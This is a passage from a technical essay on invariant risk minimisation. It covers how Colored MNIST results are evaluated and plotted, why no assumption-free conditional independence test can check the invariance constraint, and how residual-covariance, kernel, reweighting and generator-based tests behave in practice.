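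The choice of settings matters even more in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that selects them by hold-one-out cross-validation, leaving out one training environment at a time and measuring accuracy there. In the environment with reversed colours, ERM gets 10.0% and IRM gets 23.1%, give or take 10.7 points. The hand calculation suggests that this happens because a colour rule is right 80% or 90% of the time in whichever training environment is left out, while a digit rule is right 75% of the time. Selecting for accuracy there favours the networks that IRM is supposed to avoid. I think this is the most serious qualification to the 2019 result, because although the constraint can identify the digit, we can't use accuracy in the training environments to tell which network relies on it.

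Accuracy in a single test environment can also be misleading. A rule that calls every green picture 1 and every red picture 0 would be right 90% of the time in the test environment, well above the ceiling for an invariant model, yet it depends entirely on colour. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages accuracy over a range of test environments. When each training step used all 50,000 pictures, as in the original practice, IRMv1 averaged 67.1% and six other IRM variants scored between 65.4% and 67.9%. With batches of 1,000 pictures, all seven scored between 67.7% and 68.8%, so much of the apparent difference between the methods had come from the batch size.

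If a network's test accuracy rises only as its training accuracy falls, that is another sign that it has not learned the invariant feature. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, plotted both accuracies during IRMv1 training and found that the curves were roughly mirror images around 50%. They concluded that the variants of IRM had failed to find invariant features. Switching from colour to digit unavoidably lowers training accuracy by 10 points, but it would bring both accuracies close to 75%. We would expect mirror images around 50% from a network that uses the colour less often and predicts at random instead.

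### Plotting the constraint

Accuracy is only indirect evidence about the constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues also examined the constraint directly by plotting P(y = 1 | h) against h, with a separate curve for each environment. They could do this because their network's output h is a single number, the logit (the logarithm of the predicted odds that y = 1). If the network meets the constraint, the curves for the two training environments coincide wherever both have data.

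The hand calculation shows what to expect from ERM. An ideal predictor fitted to the pooled data has four possible outputs, one for each combination of digit group and colour. In predicted probabilities, they are 0.056, 0.346, 0.654 and 0.944. The true probabilities are:

| Predicted probability | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056 | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.75 |
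| 0.346 | 0.429 | 0.25 | 0.964 |
| 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.75 | 0.036 |
| 0.944 | 0.923 | 0.964 | 0.25 |

The training curves rise together and differ by at most 0.18, but the test curve is completely different. So a violation that looks small in training can become very large when p changes.

In the plots of the trained networks, IRM's curves are closer together than ERM's, both for the two training environments and for all three. They still don't coincide, and they are furthest apart at very high and very low values of h. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that the reason is sample size. Few pictures have extreme values of h, so small differences between the environments there are hard to estimate and therefore hard to remove in training.

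The explanation is numerically plausible. If 100 pictures from each environment fall in some narrow range of h, and about 90% of them have label 1, the estimated difference in that share between the two environments has a standard error of 0.04, which is as large as the true difference between 0.923 and 0.964. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 490 pictures from each environment.

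Sample size may not fully explain the gaps between the curves, because the network was trained with IRMv1, whose penalty reduces each environment to a single number and does not compare the curves at each h. In principle, the curves could differ even with unlimited data. The greyscale network can help separate the two explanations because it is invariant by construction, so any gap between its curves must come from sampling. If IRM's curves had a larger gap in the tails, with similar numbers of pictures there, that would point to a cause other than sampling. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the greyscale network too, but they did not measure the gaps.

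Sampling also affects the correct representation. Each training environment has about 12,500 pictures of the digits 5 to 9. The share with label 1 is close to 0.75 in both environments but typically differs between them by about 0.005, so even the digit fails a test of exact equality in the sample. Kamath and colleagues imitated this with three environments whose label-flip probabilities were 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 instead of 0.25, with similarly small changes to the colour flips. A strict version of IRM, which required one linear predictor to be exactly optimal in all three, then found only the predictor that ignores its input. Any practical check therefore needs some tolerance, but it must be small enough to exclude colour.

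*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) compares thirteen training methods on a version of the task in which a bright marker in the corner replaces colour. It avoids the problem by using the same pictures and label flips in all four training environments and fixing the number of flips for each digit. The digit's relation to the label is therefore identical in every training environment, in the sample as well as in theory.

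Yoshida and Naganuma replaced the visual comparison with a number. They sorted pictures into bins by predicted probability and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. They then compared this average, called the expected calibration error, across environments. A network that is overconfident by 0.1 everywhere is badly calibrated but can still meet the constraint. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and several of its variants had similar calibration errors in the training and test environments, and a variant that also compresses the representation was the most consistent across environments.

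Equal calibration errors are weaker evidence than matching curves, though. A network that is overconfident by 0.1 in one environment and underconfident by 0.1 in another has the same calibration error in both but violates the constraint. Yoshida and Naganuma exclude this case by assuming that networks are always overconfident. Even then, averaging over the bins can hide differences at particular values of h.

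### Why this task is unusually easy to check

Few problems allow a plot like this. Here the label is binary, so the expected label determines its whole distribution, and one curve per environment is enough to show it. The output is a single number, so a modest number of bins covers its range, and most bins contain many pictures. Creager and colleagues also used bins in their analysis, because they found the constraint difficult to quantify for a continuous representation. If Φ(x) were a list of 50 numbers, splitting each into just two bins would give about 10¹⁵ cells to fill.

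It also helps that the spurious feature is known, because we can compute the right answer in advance, train a greyscale network for comparison, and recolour the pictures to create as many environments as we like. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), for example, uses colour flips of 0.1 and 0.4 in training. The expected label for red is then 0.9 in one half of the data and 0.6 in the other, which triples the sufficiency gap. On the pooled data, colour and digit each predict the label with 75% accuracy. Nobody can remove all the spurious features from photographs of cows, because nobody has a full list of them.

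It isn't always obvious that a model should discard a feature, even when the feature is known. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a version of the task in which the label depends on whether the digit is odd or even. In one setting colour is only correlated with the label, while in another it directly affects the label by an amount that varies between environments. Colour violates the constraint in both settings because the expected label given colour changes between environments. But in the second setting colour carries useful information, which the paper's method tries to keep by modelling the environments explicitly.

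### Matching the features within each class

Colored MNIST can't show that the constraint is better than matching the distribution of Φ(x) within each class, because both conditions select the digit. Among pictures with label 1, 75% show a digit from 5 to 9 in every environment, so the digit satisfies the matching condition. Colour doesn't, because 80% of these pictures are red in one training environment and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods that match these distributions could in principle solve the task as well as IRM.

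The two conditions would give different results if the mix of digits changed, as they did for the feature with values a and b. If the digits 5 to 9 made up 80% of the pictures in one environment instead of half, the digit would still meet the constraint but would fail the test of matching within classes.

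## A theorem: no test works without assumptions

The Colored MNIST plots let us compare expected labels by eye. A statistical test would replace that judgement with a rule for deciding, from the data, whether to reject a null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the label y is independent of the environment e given the representation, which is equivalent to the constraint when labels are 0 or 1.

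A test's level is its rate of false alarms, and its power is the rate at which it detects a real difference. These were 5% and 80% in the comparison of red pictures from the two training environments. Rejecting at random one time in twenty, without using the data, also gives a level of 5%, but the power is only 5% however large the real difference is. A test whose power never exceeds its level is therefore no better than rejecting at random.

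A test's level has to bound its rate of false alarms under every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, because nobody knows which one produced the data. For the red pictures, these distributions differ only in the common share, but for a continuous representation they vary enormously, and some look just like violations.

### The theorem of Shah and Peters

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no valid test can do better than random rejection when the conditioning variable is continuous. Let 𝒫 contain every distribution of (h, y, e) in which h has a density and y is independent of e given h. Let Q be any distribution in which h has a density but y and e are dependent given h. Then, for any test,

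$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal P} P(\text{test rejects}) \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(\text{test rejects}) \le \alpha .$$

The result holds for every sample size and every level α, even if all the variables are bounded. It also holds if the test only has to achieve level α in large samples, provided that a single sample size must be large enough for every distribution in 𝒫.

Shah and Peters state the theorem for variables with a joint density, but they remark that only the conditioning variable has to be continuous. One of the other two can be a label recording which of two distributions each case came from. The theorem therefore rules out an assumption-free test of whether two conditional distributions are equal, which is the test needed to check the constraint with two environments. Invariant causal prediction has the same problem when used without assumptions about the form of its regressions.

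Valid tests can fail to detect even large violations of conditional independence, not just the small ones that are hard to detect in any problem. For bounded variables, Shah and Peters construct a dependent distribution that, compared with any conditionally independent one, gives some event a probability that differs by about 1/24 or more. Valid tests still have no power against this distribution.

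### Two samples of a fixed size

The theorem assumes that each case is an independent draw of h, y and e together, so the number of cases from each environment is random. Researchers more often have a fixed number from each environment, such as the 25,000 pictures in each training environment of Colored MNIST. The values of e are then not independent, because once all 25,000 pictures from the first environment have been drawn, the rest must come from the second.

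Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) proved the theorem for this design in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*. They assume that the label and the features have a joint density in each environment, and that the features have the same support in both, so the test's failure is not due to a lack of overlap.

Their proof turns any two-sample test into a test of the kind that Shah and Peters consider. The two-sample test needs n₁ cases from the first environment and n₂ from the second. The new test takes N independent cases, each drawn from the first environment with probability n₁/(n₁ + n₂). If there are enough cases from both environments, it applies the two-sample test to the first n₁ cases from the first environment and the first n₂ from the second, and returns the result. Otherwise, it does not reject.

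This procedure never has a higher false-alarm rate than the two-sample test, so its level is valid and its power is at most α. The power of the two-sample test is therefore at most α/(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that one environment supplies too few cases. When n₁ = n₂, Lee and colleagues bound ε by 8/N. Nobody has to collect these N cases, so N can be large enough to bring ε as close to 0 as we like, and the power of the two-sample test is therefore at most α.

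### Dependence hidden in fine detail

If Φ(x) records only the colour, thousands of pictures share each value, and a test can compare their labels across environments. But a continuous h almost never takes the same value twice, so each value has at most one label and there is nothing to compare. A test therefore has to pool pictures with nearby values of h. This is safe only if the distribution of the labels changes little between nearby values, which the null hypothesis does not require.

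*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which A′, B′ and C are independent standard Gaussian variables, D is the digit in the thirtieth decimal place of C, A = D + A′ and B = D + B′. Since A and B both contain D, their correlation is about 0.89, and neither appears related to C. But C determines D, and A′ and B′ are independent noise, so A and B are independent given C, and a test that rejects conditional independence here gives a false positive.

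The same construction applies to the cow and camel pictures. Suppose h measures how green the background is, and at some shade of green, 80% of the pictures show cows in one country and 90% in the other. If we change the thirtieth decimal place of h to be even for every cow and odd for every camel, h determines the animal in both countries. The expected label at each h is then the same in both, either 0 or 1, so the constraint holds. The original and altered data agree to 29 decimal places, so a test that ignores later digits rejects the null hypothesis equally often on both, although it is false for the original data and true for the altered data.

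A test that checks the thirtieth decimal place would detect the label in this example, but the label could be encoded in the hundredth place instead. The statistician has to choose the test first, and the proof then shows how to encode the label so that this test misses it.

Shah and Peters argue by contradiction. Suppose that a test with level α rejects with probability above α under some dependent distribution Q. The proof then takes these steps:

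1. Assume for now that the data sets on which the test rejects form a finite collection of boxes, so that tiny changes to the data rarely alter the verdict.
2. Write h and one of the other variables in binary, cut both off after many digits, and append the digits of the other variable to those of h. The new h determines that variable, so the null hypothesis holds.
3. Add noise that gives the variables a density but is too small to obscure the appended digits.
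4. If the cut-off comes late enough, the data have moved so little that the test still rejects with probability above α. This contradicts its level.

A real test's rejection region might be more intricate than a collection of boxes, so Shah and Peters approximate it with boxes. They then consider many ways to hide the digits, each producing a different distribution. Because these distributions overlap so little, at least one of them puts little probability where the boxes and the true region disagree.

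*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument. We draw a long list of J cases from Q and treat the list as a population. All J values of h are different, so each comes with a single label and a single environment, and y and e are trivially independent given h. If we sample n cases from this list with replacement, the null hypothesis holds, so the test rejects with probability at most α. If we sample without replacement, the n cases are ordinary cases from Q.

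The two ways of drawing differ only when some case is drawn twice, which happens with probability below n²/J. With n = 1,000 and J = 10⁹, that probability is below 0.1%, so a test at the 5% level has a power of at most 5.1%. A longer list brings this limit as close to 5% as desired.

The constraint applies only where environments overlap, but no value of h on this list occurs in both environments. We can fix this by keeping one label for each h and drawing the environment afresh each time a case comes up, with the probabilities that Q gives the environments for that h and label. Both environments can then occur at the same h, and h still determines the label.

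This proof is simpler because it lets the null hypothesis include representations with a countable set of values, which Shah and Peters do not need. It also answers the objection that every real representation is discrete because computers store numbers to a finite precision. Kim and colleagues show that a valid test's power depends on whether values of h repeat. If h is spread evenly over K values, every valid test loses its power when K grows much faster than n⁴.

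For example, splitting each of 50 features in two gives about 10¹⁵ cells. If all the cells are equally common, the bound of Kim and colleagues implies that a test at the 5% level has power below 6% with 100 pictures. The bound becomes uninformative for much larger samples, but even among 50,000 pictures, the chance that at least two share a cell is about one in a million.

### Why shuffling works for simpler comparisons

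Comparing two distributions is much easier when there is nothing to condition on. To test whether cows are equally common in two countries, we can compute the difference between their shares of cow pictures, then shuffle the country labels among the pictures many times and recompute it each time. If cows are equally common in both, all assignments of the labels are equally likely, so the real difference is among the largest 5% at most 5% of the time. This permutation test has a valid level at every sample size, for every distribution.

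The method fails for the constraint because h may be related to both the country and the animal. Shuffling the countries among all the pictures destroys the relation between country and h, so the shuffled data can look quite different from the real data even when the constraint holds. A valid shuffle would have to swap countries only between pictures with the same h, which is impossible if every picture has a different value of h.

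Some conditions that resemble the constraint, but are not equivalent to it, do not have this problem. A permutation test can check whether Φ(x) has the same distribution in both environments, which is an ordinary two-sample question. Checking whether the distributions match within each class is just as easy when there are only a few classes, because the conditioning variable is the label and many pictures share each label.

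### From whole distributions to expectations

With real-valued labels, the constraint requires only equal expected labels, which is weaker than conditional independence but harder to test.

If two label distributions are equal, their expectations are equal too. So a test that raises false alarms at most 5% of the time whenever the expectations are equal also does so whenever the distributions are equal. The theorem then limits its power to 5% whenever the distributions differ, including whenever the expectations differ. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, draw the same conclusion about tests of whether one variable helps to predict the mean of another, given a third.

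Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, put a number on the difficulty within a single environment. Suppose that a procedure produces an interval for the expected label at a new value of h, and that for every possible distribution the interval contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. If h is continuous, the label lies between 0 and 1, and its variance given h is at least σ², then

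$$\text{average width} \;\ge\; 2(1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2,$$

however large the sample. A label that equals 1 with probability 0.8 at every h has variance 0.16, so a 95% interval must be at least 0.30 wide on average. The difference between the two countries in the cow example is only 0.1. The intervals can't shrink because a finite sample is compatible both with a smooth curve and noisy labels and with a jagged curve that passes through every label.

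All these results hold even when the representation is a single number, so they apply to the logits in the Colored MNIST plots. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a version for calibration error. Without assumptions, no reliable upper limit on the calibration error of a continuous score can be smaller than the average distance between the score and the 0-or-1 label. For a perfectly calibrated score that stays close to 0.8, this distance is about 0.32, so no one could certify that its calibration error is small.

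The calibration errors that Yoshida and Naganuma compared across environments avoid this limit because they average over bins. But the binned error is never larger than the true error, and it can be far smaller. In an example from the book, the score is always very close to 0.5, while the true probability is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half. The true calibration error is 0.5, but the binned error with two bins is almost zero.

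### Assumptions that make a test possible

Nobody expects a trained network to store labels in the thirtieth decimal place, and He and colleagues doubt that such constructions explain why popular tests often fail in practice. Ruling out these constructions still requires an assumption, and that assumption determines which pictures a test may pool.

The theorem does not apply if h takes only a few values, because a test can examine each value separately and combine the results. Dividing a continuous h into bins leaves only a few values, so the binned version can be tested this way. By a formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues, 1,000 pictures in a bin give a 95% interval of ±0.043 around the bin's average label, with no assumption about the distribution.

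The comparison then tests the binned representation, which can break the constraint when the original satisfies it, or satisfy it when the original breaks it. Merging two feature values had the same effect in the first section. A model can avoid the mismatch by rounding its own features so that w receives only the bin, but this loses some information.

**Smoothness.** Pooling is also safe if the label and environment distributions change slowly with h. Kim and colleagues study tests that shuffle within bins. Let d be the width of the widest bin, and let L limit how fast the conditional distributions change, as measured by a standard distance between distributions, the Hellinger distance. If the null hypothesis holds, then

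$$P(\text{test rejects}) \;\le\; \alpha + C\sqrt{n}\,L^2d^2$$

for some constant C. Oddly, more data make false alarms harder to control. With 16 times as many pictures, the bins must be half as wide to keep the same bound, because a larger sample reveals smaller differences within a bin. Narrower bins hold fewer pictures, which costs power.

A straight line is a much stronger assumption, which is why about 1,000 samples per environment were enough in the regression example. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead assumes that one variable tends to rise with the conditioning variable. This assumption would be natural for a score meant to rise with the probability of a cow.

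In *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) require only one of the two conditional distributions, either the label's or the environment's, to vary smoothly with h. They also prove that this smoothness assumption is testable, and they describe the resulting test as assumption-free in a precise sense. This does not contradict the theorem, because a finite sample can provide evidence against a stated degree of smoothness but cannot establish that it holds.

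**Known conditional distributions.** Shah and Peters note that a valid and useful test exists if the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable is already known. For the constraint, knowing what proportion of the pictures at each h comes from each environment would be enough. He et al. construct a valid test that detects every fixed violation in large enough samples, provided that certain conditional averages are known exactly, and conclude that the main difficulty is estimating those averages. Estimating the environment proportions requires no labels, so a large stock of unlabelled pictures would help, but the estimate still depends on some smoothness in h.

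Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee, which is that for each null distribution separately, the rate of false alarms eventually falls to α or below as the sample grows. No single sample size has to be enough for all of them. The t-test for a zero mean has this guarantee. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no test of a zero mean can have power if its level must hold uniformly, yet the t-test eventually detects any non-zero mean when the variance is finite.

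Sutherland (2026) proved in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that, for any conditional independence test with the weaker guarantee, there are violations against which its power stays arbitrarily close to α, or below it, even with unlimited data. Two earlier papers had claimed tests that would eventually detect every violation, but their proofs contained errors.

Still, Sutherland constructs a test whose power eventually exceeds the significance level α against every violation as the sample grows, and approaches 1 if a measure of the dependence is above a threshold chosen in advance. At the 5% level, the test detects a violation half as large as the threshold 52.5% of the time in the limit. But the guarantee gives no sample size at which the false-alarm rate is controlled, so a researcher with 25,000 pictures from each environment cannot know whether that is enough.

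## What present tests can do when the representation has many dimensions

Telling an expected label of 0.8 from one of 0.9 takes about 200 pictures from each environment, as with the red pictures in Colored MNIST. To make the same comparison with continuous features, we can divide the range of each feature into ten bins. Three features then give 1,000 cells, and testing every cell separately would take 200,000 pictures from each environment. Ten features give ten billion cells and would take two trillion pictures.

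### Pooling evidence across cells

Testing each cell separately is wasteful, because the constraint fails if the expected labels differ in any cell. A pooled test estimates the squared difference in each cell, subtracts the part due to sampling noise, and adds up the results. Lee and colleagues list the binning tests of Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2021) among the tests that researchers can adapt to compare two environments.

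Pooling greatly reduces the number of pictures needed if the violation is widespread. If the expected labels differ by 0.1 in every cell, in either direction, the number needed per cell falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cells. With 1,000 cells, about 3 pictures per cell from each environment are enough for 80% power at the 5% level, so each environment needs 3,000 pictures instead of 200,000. If only one cell has a difference, pooling makes it harder to find, because the other 999 cells add only noise.

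Ten features are too many even for a pooled test. Estimating a squared difference takes at least two pictures from each environment in the same cell. If the pictures spread evenly over ten billion cells, we would need about 45 million from each environment to expect one such cell, and over 300 million to detect the violation with 80% power. If the differences all have the same sign, a cell with one picture from each environment is informative, and about 1.4 million pictures from each are enough. These figures are too high for real features, which cluster, but they show why nobody relies on a grid for the output of a neural network.

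It doesn't help to estimate the label's distribution in each environment and then compare the two estimates. With 3 pictures in a cell, the average label has a standard error of about 0.2, which is twice the difference we are looking for. The pooled test works because we know how much of the squared difference to expect from noise, which we don't know for a neural network's estimates. Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, point out that if the two distributions are equal, the gap between two fitted functions consists almost entirely of estimation error. That makes it hard to say how large a gap should count as evidence.

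### Residual covariance

Practical tests replace the grid with regressions, which can use whatever structure the data have. The simplest is the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters proposed together with their impossibility theorem. It uses one regression to predict the label y from h and another to predict the environment from h, with e equal to 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. It then multiplies the two prediction errors for each case:

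$$R_i = \big(y_i-\hat y(h_i)\big)\big(e_i-\hat e(h_i)\big), \qquad T = \sqrt{n}\;\frac{\text{mean of } R_i}{\text{standard deviation of } R_i}.$$

If y is independent of e given h and the regressions are accurate, T is approximately standard normal in large samples. The test rejects when T is far from zero.

Let π(h) be the proportion of cases at h that come from the first environment, and let m₁(h) and m₂(h) be the expected labels in the two environments. With perfect regressions, the mean of R estimates

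$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(h)\,(1-\pi(h))\,(m_1(h)-m_2(h))\big].$$

So the test compares expected labels, as the constraint requires, and a difference in noise levels alone does not make it reject.

The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Each regression can therefore converge fairly slowly, as long as its typical error falls faster than n^(−1/4). The product matters because the bias in the mean of R is the average product of the two errors. With 10,000 pictures, half from each environment, and expected labels near 0.85, the mean of R has a standard error of about 0.0018. If both regressions are typically off by 0.1, and in the same places, the bias is 0.01, or more than five standard errors. The test will then almost certainly reject a representation that meets the constraint. With errors of 0.03, the bias is only half a standard error.

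The measure also averages over h before comparing environments, so positive and negative differences can cancel, as they do in Colored MNIST. Between the first training environment and the second, the expected label rises from 0.8 to 0.9 for red pictures and falls from 0.2 to 0.1 for green ones. Half of the pictures in each environment are red, so the average change is exactly zero, and the test has no useful power against colour, the feature the task was built around.

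One remedy is to multiply each R by a weight that depends on h, such as +1 for red and −1 for green. A version by Scheidegger and others, described by He and colleagues, learns the weights by predicting the sign of R. If the prediction is perfect, the test measures the average absolute value of the covariance.

Testing the two sets of residuals for any kind of dependence can lead to rejecting conditional independence when it holds, as an example from Shah and Peters shows. Suppose each of two variables equals h times its own independent noise term. The variables are independent given h, and the correct prediction for both is always 0. But both residuals tend to be large when h is far from 0, so a sufficiently sensitive test of dependence would reject.

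Lee and colleagues adapt these tests to samples of a fixed size. They use slightly fewer cases than the sample contains, and they draw the number that come from the first environment from a binomial distribution. With their settings and 25,000 pictures from each environment, this discards about 600 of the 50,000. Any conditional independence test that has uniform large-sample guarantees still has them after this change.

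### Kernel tests

Kernel tests look for differences that cancel in the overall average. A kernel k(h, h′) measures how similar two values of h are, typically falling from 1 towards 0 as they move apart at a rate set by a width parameter. For 0-or-1 labels and two environments, the statistic of the kernel-based conditional independence test can take the form

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} k(h_i,h_j)\,R_i R_j .$$

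In Colored MNIST, a kernel k that is 1 for two pictures of the same colour and 0 otherwise keeps the red and green differences from cancelling. If k is instead 1 for every pair, the statistic is essentially the square of R's average. He et al. use this to show that the generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case of the kernel test.

They then examine how to choose the kernel's width. In their simulation, two variables have a correlation given h that follows a sine wave in h and averages zero. A very wide kernel cancels the positive and negative parts, and a very narrow one leaves almost no pairs to compare. The best width depends on how fast the correlation oscillates, so it may be unrelated to the width that suits the regressions. Earlier work had reused the regression kernel, and He and colleagues show that this can remove most of the test's power.

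They propose choosing the kernel width that maximises the test's estimated power on separate data. This works when there is a real dependence, but it can also raise the false rejection rate. The errors of the two regressions are usually smooth functions of h, so their product also varies smoothly with h, and a kernel chosen for power may pick up that pattern. When He and colleagues trained the regressions on 200 cases, the false rejection rate rose sharply for some widths. With 1,000 training cases, it stayed near the intended 5% for every width they tested.

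Another of their simulations had several conditioning features. When the regressions and the dependence involved the same feature, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 21% of the time and never missed a real dependence. When they involved different features, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 10% of the time and missed a real dependence 8% of the time.

More test data can make the problem worse. The rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the bias from a fixed pair of regressions stays the same, so the test almost always rejects when the sample is large enough. Training the regressions on separate data does not prevent this, because both can still be wrong in the same places. I find this a more useful warning than the impossibility theorem, because ordinary underfitting alone can cause this failure.

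### Density-ratio reweighting

Another approach reweights the cases from one environment so that the features have the same distribution in both, then applies an ordinary two-sample test. Let f₁(h) and f₂(h) be the densities of h in the two environments, and let r(h) = f₁(h)/f₂(h). If the label has the same distribution given h in both environments, weighting each case from the second by r(h) gives the pair (h, y) the same distribution as in the first. Suppose half of the pictures from the first country have a green background, but only a quarter of those from the second do, and the rest have a beige one. Each green picture from the second country then gets a weight of 2, and each beige one a weight of 2/3.

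We can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to predict the environment from h, which requires no labels. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to make the next comparison. The first is to train a second classifier to predict the environment from h and y together. With 0-or-1 labels, this classifier's weighted accuracy should be 50% if the constraint holds. The second is to use the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel measure of the distance between two distributions.

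Both depend on accurate weights, and the classifier version needs the squared error of the estimated ratio to shrink faster than is usual even for simple parametric models. Lee and colleagues therefore use 80% of the data in this step to estimate the ratio. A few very large weights can also dominate the result. In one of their simulations, there are ten Gaussian features, and four of them differ by one standard deviation between environments. The mean squared weight is then e⁴, or about 55, so by a standard rule of thumb the second sample is worth about a fifty-fifth of its actual size. They compared this with a version that cut every feature off at ±0.5, which keeps the ratio bounded. The expected label differed by 0.5 between environments in both versions. With a sample size of 2,000, the tests detected the difference this often:

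| Test | Unbounded ratio | Bounded ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised covariance measure | 70% | 93% |
| Fast approximation to the kernel test | 61% | 96% |
| Reweighting, then a kernel comparison | 9% | 100% |
| Reweighting, then a classifier | 9% | 99% |
| Reweighted rank test | 69% | 100% |

No test was best in every scenario. The generalised covariance measure did well here but lost power in a second scenario with noisier labels. The fast kernel approximation rejected a true null hypothesis up to 17% of the time in this scenario with a sample size of 200.

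The rank test in the last row comes from Hu and Lei. It gives each case a score and uses the weights to estimate how often a case from one environment scores lower than a case from the other. If the label distributions are equal, this frequency is one half for any score. Chen and Lei (2024) conclude from this, in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, that a poor score reduces power but does not cause false rejections, whereas poor weights can. They add a correction that removes the leading effect of errors in the weights, so errors that shrink faster than n^(−1/4) are acceptable.

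High dimension makes the weights much worse, because small shifts in many features multiply. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, simulated 100 features that each differed by 0.4 standard deviations between environments. Even with the exact ratio, the mean squared weight is e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, so a sample of 1,000 has an effective size of less than one. The label had the same distribution given the features in both environments, yet two versions of the rank test rejected 39.8% and 53.2% of the time. When the features also had the same distribution in both environments, the rates were 4.8% and 6.2%. When Zhu and Zhao doubled the sample to 2,000 per environment, the second version still rejected 47.4% of the time.

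### The collapse of joint kernel comparisons

Large weights are not the only obstacle. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models*, prove that comparing (h, y) with a kernel fails in high dimension even if h has exactly the same distribution on both sides and no weights are necessary. Their lemma concerns a kernel on the pair that multiplies a kernel on y by a kernel f(‖h − h′‖/γ) on h, where γ is the width. If the scaled distance between two independent draws of h settles down to a constant a > 0 as the number of features grows, then

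$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big((h,y_1),(h,y_2)\big) \;\longrightarrow\; f(a)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(y_1,y_2),$$

where y₁ and y₂ are the labels on the two sides and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy.

The condition usually holds when researchers set γ to the median distance between points, which is common practice. For 200 independent Gaussian features, the distance between two random points varies by only about 5% around its average. The kernel on h is then nearly the same for every pair, so the test can compare only the overall label distributions. In the cow example, half of the pictures from each country show cows, so the limit is zero even though the background predicts the animal differently in the two countries.

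The same reasoning applies to reweighting followed by a kernel comparison, since exact weights make the distribution of h the same in every environment. It also affects the kernel test built on residuals. If k is nearly the same for every pair, that test reduces to the square of the average R, so differences of opposite sign cancel again.

Jin and colleagues confirmed the collapse in a simulation with two responses. The first was the sum of two features plus noise. The second was the same, except that the sign of the sum was flipped at random. Flipping changes how the response depends on the features but not the response's overall distribution. All other features were irrelevant. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which each test rejected the null hypothesis, with 800 cases and a flip probability of 0.6.

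| Number of features | Generator-based test | Nearest neighbours | Joint kernel | Fitted conditional means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no second feature to add) | 95.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 99.2 | 100 | 91.6 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 58.4 | 6.4 | 93.8 |
| 2,000 | 50.0 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 12.6 |

With 200 or more features, the joint kernel test rejected about as often as it would by chance, even with a flip probability of 0.8. A test that smooths over neighbouring values of h never rejected. But with few features, the generator-based test was often the weakest. With one feature and a flip probability of 0.2, it detected the difference 16.4% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the test that compares fitted conditional means.

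The generator-based test trains two models that produce random responses for any given h, one for each kind of response. With 0-or-1 labels, such a generator is just a classifier that outputs a probability, plus a weighted coin. Jin and colleagues train the generators on half of the data and compute the statistic on the other half, then swap the halves. For 0-or-1 labels, the statistic is essentially the average of

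$$(y_1-y_2)\,\big(\hat p_1(h)-\hat p_2(h)\big),$$

divided by its standard error, where p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the estimated probabilities. If y₁ and y₂ have the same distribution given h, the first factor averages zero at every h, so errors in the estimates add no bias. The generators therefore only need to become accurate eventually, at any speed.

But this advantage depends on having both y₁ and y₂ at the same h. Jin and colleagues study paired responses of this kind, which arise when someone compares a simulator's output with real outcomes for the same inputs. A picture from one country has no counterpart from the other with the same h, so the paired test can't check the constraint on separate environments, although the lemma still explains why a joint kernel comparison would fail there. The joint kernel test and the comparison of fitted conditional means are designed for separate samples, so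 Jin and colleagues ran them on separate halves of the data. Those two columns are more relevant to checking the constraint.

### Generators for separate environments

Gao and colleagues create the missing counterparts by training a generator in each environment and applying it to the features from the other. Each picture from the first country then has two labels for the same h, its real one and one generated by the second country's model. With 0-or-1 labels, the two should be indistinguishable if the constraint holds. The test statistic is the largest average product of the discrepancies in the two environments, taken over combinations of functions from a large family.

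Because of the multiplication, the errors of the two generators also multiply when the distributions are equal. It is enough for both errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and if one shrinks faster still, the other can shrink more slowly. This requirement is stronger than in the paired case. Gao and colleagues assume this accuracy and do not derive it for any particular neural network. They also have to repeat the search for each of the 100 artificial samples they use to set the rejection threshold.

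Zhu and Zhao avoid the search by returning to products of residuals. They mix each label with random noise in random proportions, then train a network to predict the label minus the noise, given the mixture, the proportion and h. This technique, flow matching, is normally used to generate images. Under mild conditions, the best predictor of this difference is the same in both environments exactly when the label's distribution given h is the same. They multiply the prediction's residual by the residual from predicting the environment, and use a kernel to look for places where the product's average is not zero. The test requires the product of the two estimation errors to shrink faster than 1/√n.

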